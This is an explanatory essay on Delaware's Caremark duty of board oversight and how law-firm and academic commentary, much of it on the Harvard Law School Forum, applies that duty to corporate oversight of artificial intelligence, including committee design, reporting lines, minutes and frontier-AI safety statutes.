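# Board oversight of AI and Caremark duties: the posts on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance

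## The Forum and the Delaware duty that its AI posts rely on

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance is a blog about the rules and habits by which directors, managers and stockholders run a company and hold one another to account. Law firms, accounting firms, proxy advisers (who tell investors how to vote their shares) and academics write for it. Since at least 2022, some contributors have argued that a company's board must oversee the risks of artificial intelligence, and that directors who ignore them expose themselves to lawsuits.

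The argument rests on Delaware law, because roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. A director of a Delaware company must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's key risks to the board, and must attend to what it reports. Lawyers call this the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case in which a judge first described it. Judges have developed it case by case since then. The leading disputes concerned medical kickbacks, money laundering, ice cream and aircraft, and none of them concerned AI.

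### The Forum and its memoranda

Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, founded the Forum in 2006. He directs the Harvard Law School Program on Corporate Governance, which operates the Forum. Two sister programs, one on institutional investors and one on law and finance, co-sponsor it. According to the Forum's page *About the HLS Forum on Corporate Governance*, the editors solicit most posts but also accept unsolicited ones, the sponsors take no position on any governance issue, and no post counts as legal advice. The Forum has more than 10,000 posts by more than 5,000 contributors, according to the same page.

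Judges also read the Forum. In *The Forum Attracts Numerous Citations from Courts, Legislators, Regulators, and National Organizations*, Groswald Ozery (2020), then a co-editor of the Forum, lists citations by federal courts in Virginia and Texas and by the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of the lawsuits described below. Leo Strine, the Delaware chief justice who wrote the most important recent opinion on the duty of oversight, once called the site "required reading among the intelligentsia" of the field. The posts are still commentary and have no legal force, even when a court has cited them.

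Most of the AI posts are adapted from earlier work and open with a line saying so, such as "This post is based on a Latham memorandum" in *Recent Developments for Directors* (Thompson, Halverstam and Cooper, 2026). A client memorandum is a short briefing that a law firm writes for clients and potential clients, often within days of a ruling, and usually also publishes on its own website. The post and the memorandum can list different authors. Three Latham partners signed *Recent Developments for Directors*, but six lawyers wrote the original memorandum. The Forum's editors file such work under "Practitioner Publications", a category that includes both *Using AI in the Boardroom* (2025) and *Roles and Responsibilities* (2026), a post on how companies adopt AI.

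The Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* on June 18, 2019. Three days later the law firm Skadden issued a memorandum on the decision by two of its partners, and on July 6 the Forum posted it as Atkins and Lockwood (2019), *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. Skadden's copy carries a notice that state law considers it advertising. Peter Atkins, one of the two partners, now sits on the advisory board of the Harvard program that operates the Forum. So does Philip Richter of the law firm Fried Frank, who co-wrote another memorandum that the Forum republished. This overlap shows close ties between the Forum and the firms that write for it, though it is not evidence that advisers pick the posts.

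These memoranda are very useful for finding out what a court decided last month. Experienced corporate lawyers write them quickly and name the opinion, so anyone can check it. They also record what lawyers are currently telling boards to do. That advice calls for more care, because the same firms sell help with board procedures and gain when directors feel exposed. It helps to separate the account of the ruling from the recommendations that follow it. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, report an August 2026 ruling that threw out every claim against the directors, yet they end with a long list of steps for boards and managers. One step is to brief the board on how peer companies handle oversight, which none of the leading cases requires.

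### Caremark and Stone v. Ritter

McLaughlin and McGovern (2020) write that the duty had "modest beginnings". Caremark International was a health-care company that paid doctors for consulting, research and patient monitoring. Some of those doctors also referred patients to it, and federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. After a four-year investigation, the company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in all. Stockholders sued the directors to recover that money for the company. The two sides settled, so the Court of Chancery had to decide only whether the settlement was fair.

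To answer that, Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, had to estimate how strong the claims were and therefore define directors' duty to supervise. In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors without cause for suspicion need not run a "system of espionage" on their employees. Allen read this narrowly to mean that directors may assume employees are honest but must still have some reporting system, because a board cannot supervise without timely information. Allen also argued that no rational director could ignore the 1991 federal sentencing guidelines, which raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that had compliance programs.

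Allen also made liability for breaching the duty very hard to establish. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system, would show the lack of good faith that liability requires. Caremark's directors were far from such a failure. They had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and expert advice that the contracts were lawful, though contestable. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement, so no director was held liable. The settlement gave the company little beyond a new compliance committee and some promises about its contracts.

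Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard. AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties, mainly because employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme. Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, writing for the court, put the duty into the form that lawyers still use. Directors can breach it in two ways:

- they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls; or
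- they set up a system and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they cut themselves off from news of problems that need their attention.

Claims of conscious failure to monitor usually depend on red flags, which are warnings that reached the directors and were so clear that ignoring them implies conscious disregard of duty. Whichever way plaintiffs argue the case, they must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. A director who knows of a duty to act and deliberately does nothing acts in bad faith, but bad oversight alone does not qualify, even if it is grossly careless.

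Holland then held that such a director breaches the duty of loyalty. Delaware directors owe both this duty (to act in the company's interest) and a duty of care (to inform themselves and pay attention). Loyalty cases typically involve self-dealing, and Allen had treated oversight as a matter of care. Holland reasoned that a director cannot be loyal to a company without at least believing in good faith that his or her actions serve it.

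Classifying the oversight duty as a duty of loyalty has practical consequences because of a Delaware statute, section 102(b)(7). The statute allows a company to include a clause in its charter, the founding document, that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Caremark and AmSouth both had such a clause. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith. The loyalty classification therefore makes a Caremark claim harder to win, since carelessness is not enough, but directors lose their usual protection from damages if the plaintiff proves bad faith.

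The business judgment rule also protects directors when they make decisions. Courts presume that the directors decided in good faith and on an informed basis, and do not second-guess the result. Allen wrote that even a decision a judge considers stupid or egregious is no ground for liability, so long as the process was rational or the directors acted in good faith. Oversight claims arise mainly where the board made no decision. But the rule applies once a board has considered the matter, because the level of detail in a reporting system is itself a business judgment.

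### Why most claims end early

A Caremark claim is nearly always a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, usually against its own directors. Any recovery goes to the company. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's affairs, including decisions about whether to sue. The stockholder must therefore either ask the board to sue or plead demand futility. To plead demand futility, the complaint must allege specific facts showing that asking would be pointless because the board could not decide impartially.

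In an oversight case, meeting this requirement means arguing most of the lawsuit at the start. In AmSouth, for example, seven of the eight current directors were outsiders who had never worked for the bank, so the plaintiffs could not say that the board was protecting its own managers. They argued instead that the directors could not judge the matter fairly because they faced a "substantial likelihood of liability". Because a charter clause shielded the directors from liability for carelessness, that likelihood existed only if they had acted in bad faith. The plaintiffs therefore had to point to specific evidence of the directors' state of mind before discovery, the stage when a court lets them demand internal documents and question witnesses.

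The plaintiffs failed. Their own complaint relied on a report by the accounting firm KPMG, which described a compliance department of nineteen people, annual presentations to the board and quarterly review by the audit committee. The judges accepted that the system had plainly not worked, but Holland held that the plaintiffs were trying to "equate a bad outcome with bad faith". According to Yim and colleagues, courts historically dismissed almost all Caremark claims at this stage, though more have survived in recent years.

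Before suing, a stockholder can make a books-and-records demand, a statutory request to inspect company documents. Minutes and board papers obtained this way can show what the directors did and didn't hear, and both are equally useful to a plaintiff.

### Marchand v. Barnhill

The court decided the appeal in *Marchand* on the basis of minutes of that kind. Blue Bell Creameries, based in Brenham, Texas, makes almost nothing but ice cream. The facts below come from the complaint and the board documents it drew on. At this stage, judges must take well-supported allegations as true and draw every fair inference in the plaintiff's favor.

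From 2009 onward, federal and state inspectors repeatedly cited the company's plants, where they saw condensation dripping into cartons, open tank lids and a spider's web near the ingredients. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Management knew, but the minutes of the 2014 board meetings contain no report of it. In April of that year the directors heard about a favorable report from a Texas environmental agency, and in September they heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well".

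In February 2015 Texas health officials notified Blue Bell that its samples had tested positive for listeria. The board met on February 19 and did not discuss it. Blue Bell began a limited recall on February 23, and according to the complaint, the directors first discussed the problem on February 25. They left the response to management. In late March, after a second recall, they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and the staff. By April 20 the company had recalled all its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three of them died. Blue Bell shut its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it took an investment that diluted the existing stockholders.

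Jack Marchand, a stockholder, inspected the company's books and sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It rejected the claim against two executives because Marchand had cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding only seven of the board's fifteen votes, one short of what he needed. It rejected the Caremark claim because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside audits and regular management reports to the board. The court took Marchand's real complaint to be that these controls had worked badly, which it said was not a breach of the duty.

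The Supreme Court unanimously reversed both rulings. One more director, a former chief financial officer who owed a 28-year career to the chief executive's family, might well be unable to decide fairly whether to sue a member of it. On oversight, Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, accepted that a court should not grade how effective a system was. The question was whether the board had made any effort to have one at board level, and the documents suggested that it had not. Before the outbreak, on the facts alleged:

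- no board committee dealt with food safety;
- no process required management to keep the board informed of food-safety practices, risks or reports;
- no schedule had the board consider food-safety risks at regular intervals, such as quarterly or twice a year;
- management received warnings that could count as red or at least yellow flags, and the minutes show no sign that it passed them on;
- the board got some favorable information but not the important reports that painted a much worse picture;
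- nothing suggests that the board discussed food safety regularly.

The directors answered that the company had to meet food-safety regulations, that inspectors visited often and that managers briefed them on "operational issues". Strine rejected this defense because those rules are aimed at the people running the plants, and following them is little evidence of what the board was doing. Managers also touch on operations at every company's board meetings, so if such briefings were enough, every board would satisfy the duty.

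Later memoranda quote the rule that comes from this, which is that directors must "try". They have to make an honest attempt to give the board itself a sensible way to monitor and hear about the company's central compliance risks. Strine wrote that food safety was "essential and mission critical" for a company that depends on one food product. Lawyers now call a risk "mission-critical" when it is so central to the business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it. Such risks usually concern legal compliance or safety.

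The duty to try demands little of boards, which keep wide discretion over how they design the system. Strine listed earlier cases that courts had rightly dismissed despite enormous harm. In the General Motors case, customers had died, but the board had a system for reporting risk, and the plaintiffs complained that it should have been better. Strine explained that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or an outside monitor existed. Marchand had to concede none of these in the Blue Bell case.

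The court held that Marchand had pleaded enough to go on to discovery and try to prove the claim, and it sent the case back to the lower court. It did not find the directors liable. Thompson Coburn's *Why 'Mission-Critical' Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* (2026), a law-firm article published outside the Forum, wrongly states that the court held that Blue Bell's board "failed to satisfy its oversight duties". The Forum's early post on AI and this duty, by Gesser, Regner and Gressel, *AI Oversight Is Becoming a Board Issue*, correctly describes a decision that allowed the claims to proceed. The difference is large for a director gauging personal risk, because a plaintiff whose claim survives a motion to dismiss must still prove it.

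*Marchand* did not change the legal test. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) says the decision was not a "sea change", and the opinion supports that reading because Strine applied the standard from *Stone v. Ritter* almost word for word. *Marchand* added an example of how a plaintiff can meet that standard, by using the board's own documents to show that nobody had arranged for the directors to hear about the company's most obvious danger.

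### Clovis, Boeing and McDonald's

In October 2019 the Court of Chancery declined to dismiss a Caremark claim against directors of Clovis Oncology, a cancer drug developer. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, by Jeffrey Saviano and colleagues, appeared on the blog of Harvard University's ethics center, not on the Forum. It quotes the court as saying that oversight of mission-critical operations must be "more rigorously exercised". Plaintiffs bringing a Caremark claim still have to show bad faith.

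The 2021 Boeing decision followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed hundreds of people. Stockholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash, according to corporate lawyer Meson's summary on the D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability. The Court of Chancery allowed the claim to proceed, and as in *Marchand*, the ruling was on allegations.

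In the 2023 McDonald's case, the same court held that corporate officers also owe the duty of oversight, each within their own area of responsibility. Meson, using examples that the court did not give, takes this to mean that a general counsel who approves a vendor's contract must also supervise what the vendor does, and that a chief compliance officer must check that a monitoring program works before certifying that it exists.

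## Deciding whether AI is a risk the board must oversee

Delaware courts have treated food safety at an ice cream maker and aircraft safety at Boeing as mission-critical. According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI as of May 2026. A board therefore has to reason from the older cases to decide whether AI is mission-critical at its company. The answer depends on what the company does with AI and which laws govern that use.

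### The argument of the 2022 Debevoise post

In April 2022 Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, argued on the Forum that some boards should oversee AI because of the Caremark duty. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies increasingly use algorithms in core business functions, and this creates risks for the whole enterprise.
2. Directors who fail to oversee compliance risks can face Caremark claims, several of which have recently survived motions to dismiss.
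3. Under *Marchand*, the board itself must try to set up a system for monitoring and reporting such risks.
4. At some companies AI is, or soon will be, a "mission-critical regulatory compliance risk".
5. Directors of those companies should therefore consider overseeing AI at board level.

The fourth step applies only to companies where AI is both central to the business and a source of regulatory risk. The post does not claim that every board has a legal duty to oversee AI, and a company can use a great deal of AI without meeting both conditions. The conclusion is a little looser, since it addresses "companies with significant AI programs", which is a larger group.

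In 2022 the fourth step was also largely a forecast, because little of what the authors cited was binding on an ordinary American company. They pointed to financial regulators in Britain, Singapore and Hong Kong who wanted boards to answer for AI-driven decisions, and to a European proposal for a general AI law. They also cited a New York requirement that insurers make a director responsible for climate risk, and expected something similar for AI.

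### Gregory's three-part approach

Gregory, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, started from a different place in a 2023 Forum post. AI falls under the board's general responsibility for overseeing management, and directors can bring to it the same habits that they apply to other risks. Gregory divides the work into three parts:

- AI as a matter of strategy and risk, including how it might disrupt the company's industry;
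- the effects of the company's AI on employees, customers, other stakeholders and the environment;
- compliance with the laws that apply to AI, and the policies and controls that support it.

This approach has no threshold, so it suits any board. The Caremark cases matter mainly to one item on Gregory's long checklist, on whether management has identified any "mission-critical compliance or safety risks" in the company's use of AI. Gregory wants the board to assign those risks to a committee for closer attention. The rest of the checklist is advice on running a company well. A board that never discusses how AI might disrupt its industry may be doing a poor job, but a court seems unlikely to call that bad faith.

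Both posts come from practicing lawyers. Academics have argued the point mainly in law journals and on other blogs.

### Tests for how much AI matters

Saviano and colleagues point out that Delaware courts have given no clear test for what is "mission-critical". From the cases, they draw two fairly firm categories. The first is a company with a single line of business that cannot operate if it breaks the rules governing that business, as with Blue Bell. The second is a company with several lines of business, where the rules govern one of the most important. They add a third, more speculative category for risks in areas the company depends on heavily, where no binding law applies but industry standards point to a duty to act.

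Law firms have offered more practical tests. Debevoise & Plimpton's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025) suggests that boards ask for regular briefings on "core AI projects", meaning those that management expects to significantly affect revenue, core risk or legal compliance controls, or the experience of large numbers of customers. The test works well for deciding what a board should hear about, but it is too broad as a guide to liability, because a project can bring in most of a company's revenue without raising any serious legal question.

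WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) proposes matching board oversight to the role AI plays in the company. AI will likely count as mission-critical where it is integral to a company's core products, safety-critical functions or heavily regulated operations. Where its role is limited, boards "may be wise to avoid adopting unnecessarily elaborate governance structures", and updating existing reporting channels may be enough. The article also cites a survey in which only 36% of boards had a formal AI governance framework, and concludes that most boards are not ready. Under the article's own approach, though, some of the boards without a framework may not need one.

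Some writers outside the Forum go much further. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) warns boards against treating the purchase of an AI tool as ordinary procurement, without the process that Delaware law "requires for mission-critical systems". This assumes that the tool is mission-critical, which has to be shown first. Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* extends the idea to any risk central to how a company "operates or generates value". But the cases it relies on, *Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing decision, both concerned safety in closely regulated industries.

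### Legal compliance and business risk

A serious objection to all the broader tests is that the duty of oversight is strongest where a company may be breaking statutes or regulations and weakest where it may only lose money.

The case law fairly consistently treats business risk differently from legal compliance risk. Zurn (2026) collected much of it in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, when dismissing the most recent claims against Boeing's directors. A 2023 decision called business risks "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks "black and white." In a 2009 case, Citigroup stockholders blamed the company's directors for losses on subprime mortgages. The Court of Chancery said that a Caremark-type duty to monitor business risk would be "fundamentally different" from existing law. A judge looking back can hardly ever tell whether directors weighed a risk properly, and letting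 stockholders sue over it would undermine the business judgment rule. Statutes and regulations give directors clearer guidance, and directors have no discretion to break the law knowingly.

The closest precedent for AI is probably *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*, a 2022 case about the software company SolarWinds. Hackers had broken into its product and used it to reach its customers. The Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission-critical for online service providers, but it dismissed the claim. It reasoned that where no statute or regulation sets a requirement, a board's decision about how much to spend on stopping criminals is a business judgment. No Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though the judge could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which liability might follow. The Delaware Supreme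 Court affirmed the dismissal.

So a risk can be mission-critical without giving stockholders a claim. This matters for AI because many of its failures, such as a bad forecast or a useless chatbot, break no law. Saviano and colleagues suggest that AI might be the extreme hypothetical because it could do so much harm. That seems to misread the passage, because the judge was imagining directors who acted in bad faith. A larger danger would not be enough without worse conduct by the board.

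Defenders of a broader duty can point to the original *Caremark* opinion, in which Allen wanted reporting systems that would let boards judge "both the corporation's compliance with law and its business performance" (quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology online digest). Later courts have given stockholders very little help with claims about business performance. Ebrahim (2025), a law professor, opposes extending the duty to cybersecurity or other risks from disruptive technology, arguing that this would in effect abolish the business judgment rule.

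A better reply is that legislators are starting to regulate AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to WilmerHale, and each one that passes can turn a business risk into a legal one. The firm also warns that many of the new statutes rely on vague standards such as industry best practice. Such laws are not "black and white", but directors who misread a vague rule in good faith should be safe, because Zurn confirms that a court will not infer bad faith from an honest belief that the company was acting lawfully.

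Plaintiffs appear to understand that the duty is strongest for legal compliance. In November 2026, stockholders sued Alphabet's board in a California federal court over the AI models of its subsidiary Google. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that the complaint accuses the directors of ignoring signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The allegations are unproven, but most concern copyright and biometric privacy law, and the complaint is not about poor AI strategy.

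### Three companies

No court has ruled on any of the following situations, so the conclusions are inferences from the cases above.

In 2021 the real estate company Zillow closed Zillow Offers, its business of buying houses, and laid off a quarter of its staff. Gesser and colleagues attribute this partly to an algorithm that failed to price homes accurately, and use the episode to show that AI creates risks for the whole company. The algorithm would easily count as a core AI project under Debevoise's later test. But if a Delaware company did the same thing and its stockholders brought a Caremark claim, they would very probably lose, because paying too much for houses is a business failure and breaks no law. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, on a 2026 ruling, makes the same point about investments that turn out badly. The claim would be stronger if the algorithm had offered less in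 some neighborhoods because of the owners' race, and the directors had known and done nothing.

Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) opens with a public company whose staff used an AI tool to draft answers for an earnings call. Nobody checked the answers thoroughly, and one misdescribed the company's compliance with federal disclosure requirements. Such a mistake can cause legal trouble, but it is weak evidence that the directors acted in bad faith. Inaccurate public statements are an old risk, and the company should already have controls for them. Saviano and colleagues list "routine AI use that results in foreseeable harm" as a possible basis for a Caremark claim, but foreseeability is a test for carelessness, and a Caremark claim requires bad faith.

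A board should still ask which uses of AI count as routine. Gregory notes that New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring tools unless the tools have been audited for bias within the past year. A company that screens job applicants with AI therefore has a legal duty that it would not have if it used AI only to summarize meetings. Management can normally handle that duty, but it becomes a matter for the board if directors receive warnings of repeated violations.

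California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers, which train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) explains that these developers must draft and implement protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the state. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of the models. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

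The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can be penalized if it "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. This ground is especially relevant to directors because it makes a company's own safety policy something close to positive law.

New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers in New York will also have to publish and follow a framework, and they will have to report incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold matches California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align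 More Closely with California*.

A frontier developer meets the conditions of the 2022 argument because it depends on one kind of product, and safety laws now apply specifically to that product. If it is a Delaware corporation and its directors have made no arrangement to hear about safety incidents or compliance with the framework, their position closely resembles that of Blue Bell's board. A claim would still need evidence of bad faith, and it would need a serious loss to be worth bringing. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company these rules cover. The larger losses would come from lawsuits, lost customers or a forced halt to the product.

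### Harm to people outside the company

A frontier model could injure people who have never dealt with its developer. The Caremark duty does little for them directly, because directors owe it to the company and its stockholders. Outsiders cannot bring a Caremark claim, and their injuries count only to the extent that they harm the company, for example through damages or fines. A safety statute can narrow this gap, because directors may not knowingly have the company break the law, even for profit. They must therefore take into account the outsiders' interests that the statute protects, whether or not stockholders care about them.

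In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025), the former chief justice who wrote *Marchand*, discusses external regulation before turning to boards. Strine cites tobacco, asbestos and opioids as evidence that companies can pay large profits to stockholders and never make good the damage they cause. He leans toward strict liability for AI at first, so a company would pay for the harm its AI does to others however careful it had been. Later, the law might allow a defense for companies with reliable evidence that their AI is safer than human decision-making alone. Strine says a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense". These are proposals for new law, and Strine does not present them as part of directors' existing duties.

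Strine suggests that boards ask one question, "how does this company use AI to make money?" At a bank that uses AI to approve loans, directors should see the system at work from both the loan officer's side and the customer's, and learn how it decides and what stops it from relying on race or gender. The question is more useful than most of the law firms' tests because a proper answer shows both how much of the business depends on AI and which laws the company could break. Strine's article stops at the summer of 2024, so it does not cover SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

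### When AI produces the warnings

A board that asks Strine's question can miss AI that earns no money. Banks use machine learning to look for money laundering, and other companies use it to sort internal complaints or watch for cyberattacks. In these cases, the software helps determine which problems the directors hear about. Matera (2026) argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, that this use of AI doesn't change the legal standard but affects how directors can prove their good faith.

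If a monitoring model fails to detect a crime, the directors have not ignored a red flag, because "a board cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes". But they may receive signs that the monitoring itself has broken down, which Matera calls "second-order red flags" in *Algorithmic Oversight*. Examples include a decline in the model's performance, or a steady rate of alerts while regulators and whistleblowers report increasing trouble. Directors who see such signs and keep trusting the system might be acting in bad faith. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on officers and experts, but Matera thinks they must understand what the system does and reconsider their reliance from time to time.

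On this view, a bank that sells no AI product may still need board oversight of AI, because its directors rely on a model to meet one of the bank's main legal obligations. The argument is plausible, but Matera overstates its support in the case law by writing as if the court had decided *Stone v. Ritter* on the basis that the directors failed to respond to repeated violations. The directors won that case. A second-order flag would also be harder to prove than an ordinary one, because fewer alerts can mean either a failing model or fewer crimes, and a plaintiff would have to show that the directors knew which it was.

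## Setting up the oversight: committees, charters, reporting lines and records

A board that decides to oversee AI has wide freedom over how to do it, because Delaware courts treat the design of a reporting system as a business judgment. Gesser and colleagues gave boards a starting list in 2022. Where AI is a mission-critical compliance risk, they wrote, directors may wish to consider:

1. putting AI on the agenda periodically, under the full board, an existing committee or a new one;
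2. learning which AI systems matter most, what data they use and what could go wrong;
3. getting updates on the resources that go into AI, and the share that goes to compliance and reducing risk;
4. making one manager or a management committee answerable for AI risk;
5. checking that management has its own AI policies, risk assessments, training and monitoring;
6. hearing about serious AI incidents and whether the company's response worked;
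7. documenting all this in minutes and board papers.

Most of the list can be traced to *Marchand*, since it includes the arrangements that Blue Bell's board lacked. Resource updates have less to do with the case law, because the SolarWinds decision largely left spending on such risks to the directors' judgment.

The Forum's 2026 posts keep nearly all of this advice. The main changes are a larger role for the full board, more doubt about AI experts, and new advice on what to tell investors.

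### Full board, existing committee or new committee

Under section 141(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, a committee can consist of a single director and exercise most of the board's powers, so all three options are allowed. Gesser and colleagues do not choose among them, but they note that some companies assign AI oversight to whichever committee handles cybersecurity.

Risk Management Magazine's *How Should Boards Govern AI and the Next Wave of Technology?* (2026), published outside the Forum, discusses the trade-offs in assigning technology oversight to the full board or to committees. Full-board oversight can work well when directors already understand technology. One industrial company dissolved its technology committee and moved oversight to the full board because of technology's strategic importance. An existing committee is a good choice if technology fits its other work and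 does not overload it. An insurance company gave technology risk to its audit and risk committee, digital investments to its finance committee and technology acquisitions to its corporate development committee.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, a February 2026 Forum post based on a Deloitte memorandum, Ammanath argues that a dedicated group can keep up with rapid changes in AI. Ammanath would also accept widening an existing committee's mandate, for example by having the audit committee plan audits of algorithms.

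Henderson and Smith (2026), in *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, warn that assigning AI oversight to one committee may cut it off from other discussions. Their Forum post, based on a memorandum by the accounting firm EY, recommends making AI a separate item at full-board meetings and giving each relevant committee a share of the oversight. They list as one sign of success that AI comes up in every discussion of strategy, talent and risk, whether or not it is on the agenda.

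Sharing AI oversight among all the committees may be good management, but it would give directors weak evidence in court. The decision in *Marchand* depended on whether the board had arranged to hear about food safety, and when every committee is responsible for a subject, all of them can easily neglect it. Most companies would probably do better to give AI compliance to one existing committee and have it report to the full board at fixed times.

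### The committee charter

Henderson and Smith want each committee's AI duties defined in its charter. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI* reports that investors who spoke to EY in late 2025 wanted to know which committees are responsible, who in management briefs the board and how often. A charter can settle these points in a few lines, and can also specify which AI risks the committee covers and when it must bring a problem to the full board.

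A charter can also hurt directors. If it requires a quarterly review and the committee skips one, a plaintiff can point to a written standard that the directors knew about and did not meet. Skipping a review is not bad faith in itself, but a charter is safer if it requires only what the committee will do.

### The manager who answers for AI

Debevoise & Plimpton returned to management responsibility in 2025, making it one of three issues for boards whose companies run core AI projects. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* says clear accountability matters more than the AI lead's title, and mentions the chief strategy officer and the chief operating officer as possible leads. But the lead PwC describes is responsible for delivering the company's AI plan, so the board should not rely on that person alone for bad news about it. Henderson and Smith even recommend evaluating every member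 of management partly on the value they get from AI. A board that takes this advice should also hear about violations and incidents from someone else, such as the chief compliance officer.

The choice also has legal consequences for the manager, because the McDonald's ruling held that officers owe their own duty of oversight within their areas of responsibility.

### What reaches the board, and when

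Directors first need to know where the company uses AI. Akerman advises them to have management map these uses, separating those for internal efficiency from those that involve regulated decisions, customer contact or safety-critical work. The map should clearly mark uses that a statute regulates. Henderson and Smith add that management should keep an up-to-date summary written for directors. They also want robust testing of AI systems before wide use, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The board should see the test results, including any failures.

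The advice on how often boards should receive updates is vague. Gesser and colleagues write of "periodic" updates, and Henderson and Smith of "regular" ones. *Marchand* is a better guide, because the lack of a fixed schedule counted against Blue Bell's board. A schedule also keeps managers from deciding whether the board hears anything. The D&O Diary reads *Marchand* to mean that reports at management's discretion cannot replace board-level oversight. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* draws a similar lesson about ad hoc updates from the 2021 Boeing decision.

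Directors need to hear some news before their next meeting. Gesser and colleagues want them briefed on serious AI incidents, but do not define "serious" or set a deadline. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog (2026), about boards that rely on AI systems for monitoring, calls for a way to escalate anomalies, declining model performance and regulatory concerns. Henderson and Smith suggest that signals of another kind, such as rising investment in competitors that specialize in AI, should prompt a review of strategy. Missing such a signal could cost the company a great deal, but it is a business risk and unlikely to make directors liable.

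Statutory deadlines are a firmer basis for an immediate report to the board. For example, directors of a frontier developer should hear of an incident no later than the state regulator does.

### What the minutes should show

Gesser and colleagues advise companies to document both the board's oversight and management's compliance work. Akerman explains that a plaintiff making a books-and-records demand examines the board record first, including how managers described the status of the company's AI. If managers told the board that a tool was still in testing while customers were already using it, the record will show that.

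Minutes protect directors only if they show the directors dealing with bad news, which Blue Bell's minutes did not. Good minutes on AI would record what the directors read, including unfavorable results, what they asked, and what they told management to do and by when. The next minutes should record whether management did it. A recorded warning with no follow-up can be worse for directors than a gap in the minutes, because it shows that they knew about the problem. Morrison Foerster cites a recent Delaware decision involving TransUnion for the point that directors who set up reporting but do not follow up on it may still face liability if the failure reflects bad faith.

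Boards also have to decide whether AI may take notes at their meetings. In a May 2026 post on the Forum, Kevin Schwartz of the law firm Wachtell Lipton lists note-taking among the new roles for AI that affect how companies create information and take responsibility for it. An automatic transcript would be a second record of the meeting and might contradict the minutes the directors approved.

### Does the board need an AI expert?

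In 2022, Gesser and colleagues suggested that a board worried about its expertise should add a director with AI experience or train some of its members. In *Board Oversight of AI* (April 2026), Gesser, Juergens and colleagues at Debevoise were more skeptical of adding a director. They argue that few people have both deep AI expertise and the qualifications to serve on a public company's board, and that very few companies depend on AI heavily enough to need such a person. Appointing one, they add, could also raise the question of why the board has no specialist in cybersecurity or political risk.

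They also expect other directors to defer to the expert, which would weaken debate and give everyone else less reason to learn. Finally, people who know AI well often have investments in AI companies or business ties to vendors, and the board would have to manage those conflicts. The authors concede that none of this should dissuade a company that finds a candidate with relevant experience and the other qualities of a good director. Their objection is to relying on one director to handle AI for the whole board.

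Ammanath of Deloitte disagrees and advises boards to consider recruiting someone who has run successful AI projects at similar organizations. Both firms have a stake in the question, since Deloitte sells AI consulting and Debevoise's alternative relies partly on legal, consulting and technical advisers.

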